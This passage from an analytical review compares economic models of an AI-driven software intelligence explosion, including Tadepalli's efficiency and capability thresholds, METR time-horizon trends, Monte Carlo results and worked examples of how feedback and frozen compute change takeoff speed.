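Newer data raise the ratio further. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows the capability ratio recalculated for METR's different trends, with the other inputs unchanged.

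| METR trend | Doubling time | Log points a year | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.29 | 2.3 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 1.53 | 2.7 |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 1.93 | 3.45 |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 2.86 | 5.1 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.31 | 4.1 |

Changing the tasks alone moved the trend since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The November figure raises the ratio only if software still accounts for the same share of the growth. In any case, a capability ratio of 4.1 can't make up for an efficiency ratio of 1.07, because both have to be above 1.

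### Fifteen long tasks

The value of k comes from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. Starting the fitted curve at two hours instead of four lowers k to 0.73 and gives a capability ratio of 1.9. Starting it at one hour lowers k to 0.52 and gives a ratio of 1.4. A test suite also leaves out projects that take people weeks or months, so the tail looks thinner than it is in real research and k comes out too high.

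Tadepalli compares his estimate with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest taking 605 hours. GDPval's k of 1.34 is close to his, but it counts every task equally instead of weighting tasks by hours. In an exact Pareto distribution, weighting by hours lowers k by 1, because long tasks take up a larger share of the hours than of the tasks. GDPval's k would then be 0.34 and the capability ratio 0.90, just below the threshold. Tadepalli warns that the two values of k aren't directly comparable, but his own range for k goes no lower than 0.52. Most GDPval jobs are nothing like AI research, so 0.34 isn't a better estimate, but it does suggest that the capability condition is less secure than a ratio of 3.45 implies.

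The fitted curve also implies that AI could already do 94% of research work, which is implausibly far above the 26% that Anthropic reported for August. In METR's November update, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In Tadepalli's sample, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours, and with a k of 1.31, only 6% would be in tasks longer than 27 hours.

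A constant error of this kind wouldn't affect the capability ratio, which depends only on how fast the horizon grows. But the gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and real work is growing. In his comparison for September 2026, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. Horizons on real work can grow a good deal more slowly and still meet the condition, because with Tadepalli's other inputs the capability ratio stays above 1 as long as the horizon doubles at least once every 15 months.

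The human times used to calculate the horizons are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the trend as well as the horizons. This is the main bias that the reanalysis couldn't test.

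The sharp threshold at the horizon is clearly unrealistic, since AI fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 starts at about 4 minutes with GPT-4, so some of the measured growth came from this easier range.

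A gradual decline in success also weakens the link between horizons and automation. If an AI's horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, each doubling of the horizon on METR's usual success curve cuts the odds of failure on any given task by 45%, whereas the sharp threshold implies a 60% cut in remaining work. If people have to redo whatever AI fails at, the capability ratio falls to about 2.3, still well above 1.

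Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. If such judgement always made up 10% of research, the human ceiling would stay at 367 times the output of the human staff. That would prevent an explosion in Tadepalli's sense, but only after research had sped up enormously.

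His model instead assumes that AI gets ever closer to automating 100% of tasks but never reaches that point. Tadepalli says this makes the model unsuitable for studying full automation. If AI did reach 100%, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

### Why 49% is not a probability

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo analysis with 200,000 draws of six inputs. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The efficiency ratio is lower than the capability ratio in 80% of draws.

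| | Median | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median capability ratio is well below 3.45 because the ranges for σ and k extend much further below the baseline values than above them. Faster growth in time horizons can't raise the 49% by much, because the efficiency condition would still fail in 44% of draws even if the capability condition held in all of them.

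Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, much of which comes from years before AI did much research. The results also depend heavily on the weights given to the four efficiency estimates. With equal weights and the same spread, the efficiency condition would hold in about 43% of draws instead of 56%. Without the 0.09 estimate, it would hold in about 70%.

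The draws also can't reflect anything the model omits, such as compute for experiments. The model also treats superhuman research taste only as higher efficiency on tasks AI can already do, so it leaves out the taste-driven explosion that the AI Futures Project considers possible.

Tadepalli then calculates how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if researchers knew one input exactly and the others stayed uncertain.

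| Input | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| k, the distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |

Knowing the last five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

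This method avoids the weakness that Davidson's reviewer found in the one-at-a-time ranking of 2023, but its results still depend on the range chosen for each input. Time horizons score zero partly because their range covers only statistical error in METR's trend, not the chance that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to real research. The range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, also looks too narrow, since it excludes one of the four estimates used to set its centre. A wider range would probably make efficiency growth even more important.

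Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency in leading models would help most, and that a government trying to slow AI progress should consider limiting efficiency before capability. In the model, lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6% would rule out an explosion at his central estimate, but it would take a 60% cut at the top of the 95% interval. A regulator would therefore need better efficiency data before it could set a useful limit.

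## What the calibrations share and where they differ

Tadepalli reports how often his simulations pass a threshold, while Davidson reports a number of years. Such results are hard to compare because the models differ in which quantities can grow and in their data. The table lists the main calibrations.

| Model | Investment | Source of r | Compute fixed? | Without feedback | With feedback | Quantity reported |
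|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | preset growth rates, faster after the "wake-up" | past growth rates: 1.25 for software, 5.2 for chips | no | 12 years | 5 years | years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | none | past growth rates, lowered to 0.5–2 | yes | – | explosion fairly likely | threshold |
| Davidson and Houlden | none | computer vision, adjusted to 1.2 for labour alone | yes | – | 57% chance of three years' progress in one | compression |
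| Chan and colleagues | none | average of three AI fields, 1.4 | yes | – | tenfold pace after 17 months | compression |
| Whitfill and Wu | none | no estimate; they measure σ | yes | – | depends on whether σ is 2.58 or near 0 | threshold |
| GATE | a planner chooses it | 1.25 and 5.2, cut to 0.44 and 1.8 | no | – | output grows over 30% a year once AI does 50–70% of tasks | economic growth |
| Innovation network model | rises with output | separate returns for each technology | no | – | singularity within six years | threshold and years |
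| AI Futures Project | projected growth that slows | past software progress and forecasters' judgement, 0.79 for research taste | no | about the start of 2028 | February 2027 | date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| Cunningham and colleagues | none | two growth rates, 1.0 | yes | – | 9% per index point, 15% needed | threshold |
| Tadepalli | none | running costs and staff growth, 1.07 | yes | – | both conditions hold in 49% of draws | threshold |

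Only Davidson reports results both with the feedback off (12 years) and with it on (5 years). Human investment follows the same rules in both, so the difference is the effect of automation. The 2028 date in the AI Futures Project's row is a rough estimate from the group's published figures.

A model can pass the threshold for an explosion without forecasting fast progress. In Tadepalli's model, an efficiency ratio of 1.07 is enough for an explosion if capability keeps up. But if β is 0.4, the growth rate at that ratio rises only as A^0.028, where A is software efficiency, so A has to double 119 times before progress is ten times as fast. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, 8.5 doublings are enough.

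The papers also define an explosion differently. Chan and colleagues use the term for AI compressing years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, but they test for the milder condition of self-sustaining acceleration. The definition of r also varies. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, so an r of 1.2 in his paper means that λ − β is 0.2, and λ/β could be anything above 1.

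The two forecasts of compressed progress are easier to reconcile. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software. By their measure, the tenfold pace of software progress in Chan and colleagues' calculation is therefore only a fivefold pace of total progress.

### One case with and without feedback

Forecasts without feedback usually assume that companies keep adding staff and chips, while forecasts with feedback often hold both fixed to test whether AI can sustain the acceleration by itself. Differences between their results therefore often reflect the growth in staff and chips as well as the feedback.

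Suppose software efficiency grows by 1 log point a year and has to rise 10,000-fold, which is ln 10,000, or 9.2 log points. If there is no feedback and investment grows just fast enough to keep the pace steady, the rise takes 9.2 years.

Now freeze staff and chips, and let AI do all the research. The growth rate then depends on how far software has come:

g_A = g₀ · (A/A₀)^(λ−β),

where g₀ is the starting rate and A₀ the starting level. Ord solves equations of this kind by adding up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/(g_A · A) years. Write u for ln(A/A₀), so that du = dA/A, and G for the total gain. Then

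t = (1/g₀) · ∫ e^(−(λ−β)u) du, with u running from 0 to ln G,

which gives

t = [1 − G^(−(λ−β))] / [g₀ · (λ−β)].

The rise takes (1 − 0.158)/0.2 = 4.2 years if λ − β is 0.2, and (6.31 − 1)/0.2 = 26.5 years if it is −0.2. When λ and β are equal, the integral is ln G/g₀, or 9.2 years again, because the feedback then exactly replaces the growth in investment.

The almost threefold slowdown, to 26.5 years, comes entirely from freezing staff and chips, not from adding feedback. To separate the two changes, let λ be 0.6 and β either 0.4 or 0.8, so that r is 1.5 or 0.75.

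With frozen inputs and no feedback, the exponent is −β instead of λ − β. With feedback and growing inputs, investment keeps rising at the rate that previously kept progress steady. After t years, research at any given level of software is therefore e^(βt) times as fast as it would be with frozen inputs, and a rise in software level that takes T years with frozen inputs takes ln(1 + βT)/β years.

| | Staff and chips keep growing | Staff and chips frozen |
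|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, no feedback | 9.2 years | 97 years |
| r = 1.5, feedback | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| r = 0.75, no feedback | 9.2 years | 1,980 years |
| r = 0.75, feedback | 3.9 years | 26.5 years |

Within each column, feedback shortens the rise. The threshold at r = 1 matters much less if investment continues. Lowering r from 1.5 to 0.75 adds 22 years when staff and chips are held fixed, but only 1.4 years when they keep growing.

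Assuming a fixed stock of chips is realistic for an acceleration that lasts a few months, but it is a poor assumption for one that lasts four years, let alone 26, because the world's stock of AI compute is tripling every year. When frozen-compute models give durations of several years, those results are better read as upper limits on how long the acceleration would take if investment continues.

The starting speed can matter as much as r. When inputs are frozen, the time required is inversely proportional to g₀, so the eightfold initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden assume would cut 4.2 years to about six months, and 26.5 years to 3.3 years. Even with r at 0.75, progress would then be faster than on the steady 9.2-year path.

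### Assumptions the models share

Most of the calibrations also rely on the same few assumptions about research. The next table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately in the 4.2-year case (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, frozen inputs), ordered by the size of the effect. The order is rough because the errors are illustrative, although several are about as large as those researchers have measured or guessed.

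| Assumption | Error tested | Years for a 10,000-fold gain | Models that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number can stand for software quality | a doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of AI researchers, or only half of one | 1.2 or 15 | Chan and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden |
| Past research inputs resemble AI labour | AI labour causes no duplication, or labour is only half of research | 1.7 or 15 | Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues |
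| The past was a balanced growth path | progress was speeding up, or slowing down, by 17% a year | 2.6 or 8.0 | Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli |
| r stays constant | λ − β falls steadily from 0.2 to −0.2 during the rise | 6.8 | Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli |
| Parameter draws are independent | parameters move together | 4.2, with a different spread | Tadepalli |

Treating software quality as one number has the largest effect because it determines how much research labour an improvement provides. Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how such a number should weigh efficiency against capability. Ord points out that a model based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He treats this as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, which would make takeoff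 faster than the models predict.

The error could also go the other way, because training a model with less compute doesn't by itself let a company run more AI researchers. If Davidson and Houlden counted a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of AI researchers instead of two, their median returns would fall from 1.2 to about 0.6, well below the threshold.

A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that estimating returns was the right approach, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. The AI Futures Project takes a small step in that direction by separating coding from research taste, but this adds parameters that are themselves hard to measure.

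Cunningham and colleagues use records of human research to predict the effect of AI research, but the expected increase in research labour is far larger than any in those records. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day. On a research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens for a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. At the central estimate, the workforce of a company with 5,000 human researchers would grow 4,000-fold.

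Takeoff will be slower than the historical r implies if millions of AI researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments. It will be faster if AI labour arrives mainly as faster thinking, which causes no duplication. Models that hold compute fixed seem more likely to overestimate takeoff speed than to underestimate it. Chan and colleagues note that returns are lower when only labour grows than when labour and capital grow together, as they did in much of the historical data.

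If past growth was not balanced, r equals the ratio of the two growth rates plus a correction:

r = g_A/g_R + (rate of change of ln g_A) / (β · g_R).

The simple ratio therefore makes takeoff look too slow if software progress was speeding up, and too fast if it was slowing down, as it was in chess. For OpenAI, the ratio is 0.96 and effort grew by 1.15 log points a year. If β were 0.4 and software progress accelerated by only 10% a year, r would be 1.18.

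Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the steady historical pace of algorithmic progress, but they don't expect it to hold if AI strongly accelerates research. Newer data could therefore make the simple ratio less accurate. If the pace of software progress doubled within a year while effort still grew by 1.15, the correction would be 1.5, larger than most estimates of r. Tadepalli has a related difficulty. With staff and chips fixed, his model has a balanced path only if the lower of his two ratios is exactly 1, but he has to estimate both ratios from years when staff was growing.

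Assuming that r stays above 1 makes the later part of takeoff too fast, and the error grows with the size of the gain. Models in which returns fall towards a limit depend on where that limit is. Davidson and Houlden estimated it mainly by asking people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain, then having others review the answers. In an online discussion, one of the two agreed that the uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Fixed compute could also lower r early on. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing.

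Whether parameters are independent affects the spread of results more than the central estimate. Tadepalli draws his six inputs independently. His efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and his capability condition in 85%, so both hold in between 41% and 56% of draws, however the two are related. His figure for both is 49%, in the middle of that range. The true share would be higher if the same discoveries improve both, and lower if developers gain capability by building models that cost more to run.

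Correlations between parameters mostly change the tails of forecasts in years. Davidson thinks he made his correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the chances of very short and very long takeoffs.

### When structure matters more than data

Davidson and GATE started with nearly the same returns to R&D, about 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips. Yet Davidson considers a software-only singularity more likely than not, while GATE can't produce one. In his model AI labour does research directly, whereas in GATE it only raises the income that pays for research, so better estimates of these returns would not settle the disagreement.

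Tadepalli's value for returns (r), 1.07, is also similar to the 1.00 that Cunningham and colleagues use. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop has a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1, whereas Tadepalli's central estimates pass both of his thresholds. Swapping their values of r would change little, since 1.07 would raise Cunningham and colleagues' figure only to 0.60.

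The two papers differ over how much research effort rises when software improves, but they could both be right because they apply to different dates. Cunningham and colleagues infer the rise from the speed-ups that AI companies' staff report now. Tadepalli's thresholds describe a distant limit in which AI supplies nearly all research effort, and his formula gives a lower answer for earlier stages. If AI can do almost every research task but supplies only as much labour as the human staff, a 1% rise in efficiency raises total effort by 0.5%, and the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 1.07, or 0.54. That is almost the same as Cunningham and colleagues' figure, though the close match is partly luck. The loop reaches the threshold only when AI supplies about 14 times as much labour as the human staff.

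Letting chips respond to better AI could reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion without any change in r. They also give a fuller condition, in which better AI brings in money for more compute. The software loop, the loop through larger training runs and the loop through more research compute then add up. Let x be the proportional rise in a company's budget for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, and data are left aside, their condition becomes

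0.56 + 6.5 · x + 6.5 · (2/3) · x > 1.

This holds when x is above about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. With the index rising about 14 points a year, revenue has grown nearly 8% per point. If budgets followed revenue, and better models caused a little over half of its growth, the loop would already sustain itself. This calculation uses the fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff, which is probably too high. It also assumes that companies can keep buying chips without driving up the price, which a single company can do more easily than the whole industry. Even so, the choice to hold chips fixed matters far more here than the difference between 1.00 and 1.07.

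Models that agree on everything measurable at the start can still make different predictions if their equations have different forms. The usual law makes the growth rate a power of A. Ord also considers dA/dt = k · A · log(A), which could describe research in which each AI researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Suppose growth under both laws starts at 1 log point a year and initially rises by 0.2 log points a year for each log point of progress. Under the power law, software improves 10,000-fold in 4.2 years and reaches infinity after five years. Under Ord's alternative, the 10,000-fold gain takes 5.2 years, and software never reaches infinity.

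Early data would barely distinguish the two laws. After one year, software would be 3.05 times as efficient under the power law and 3.03 times under the alternative. After two years the gap would be only 10%, far smaller than the disagreement between published measurements of software progress.
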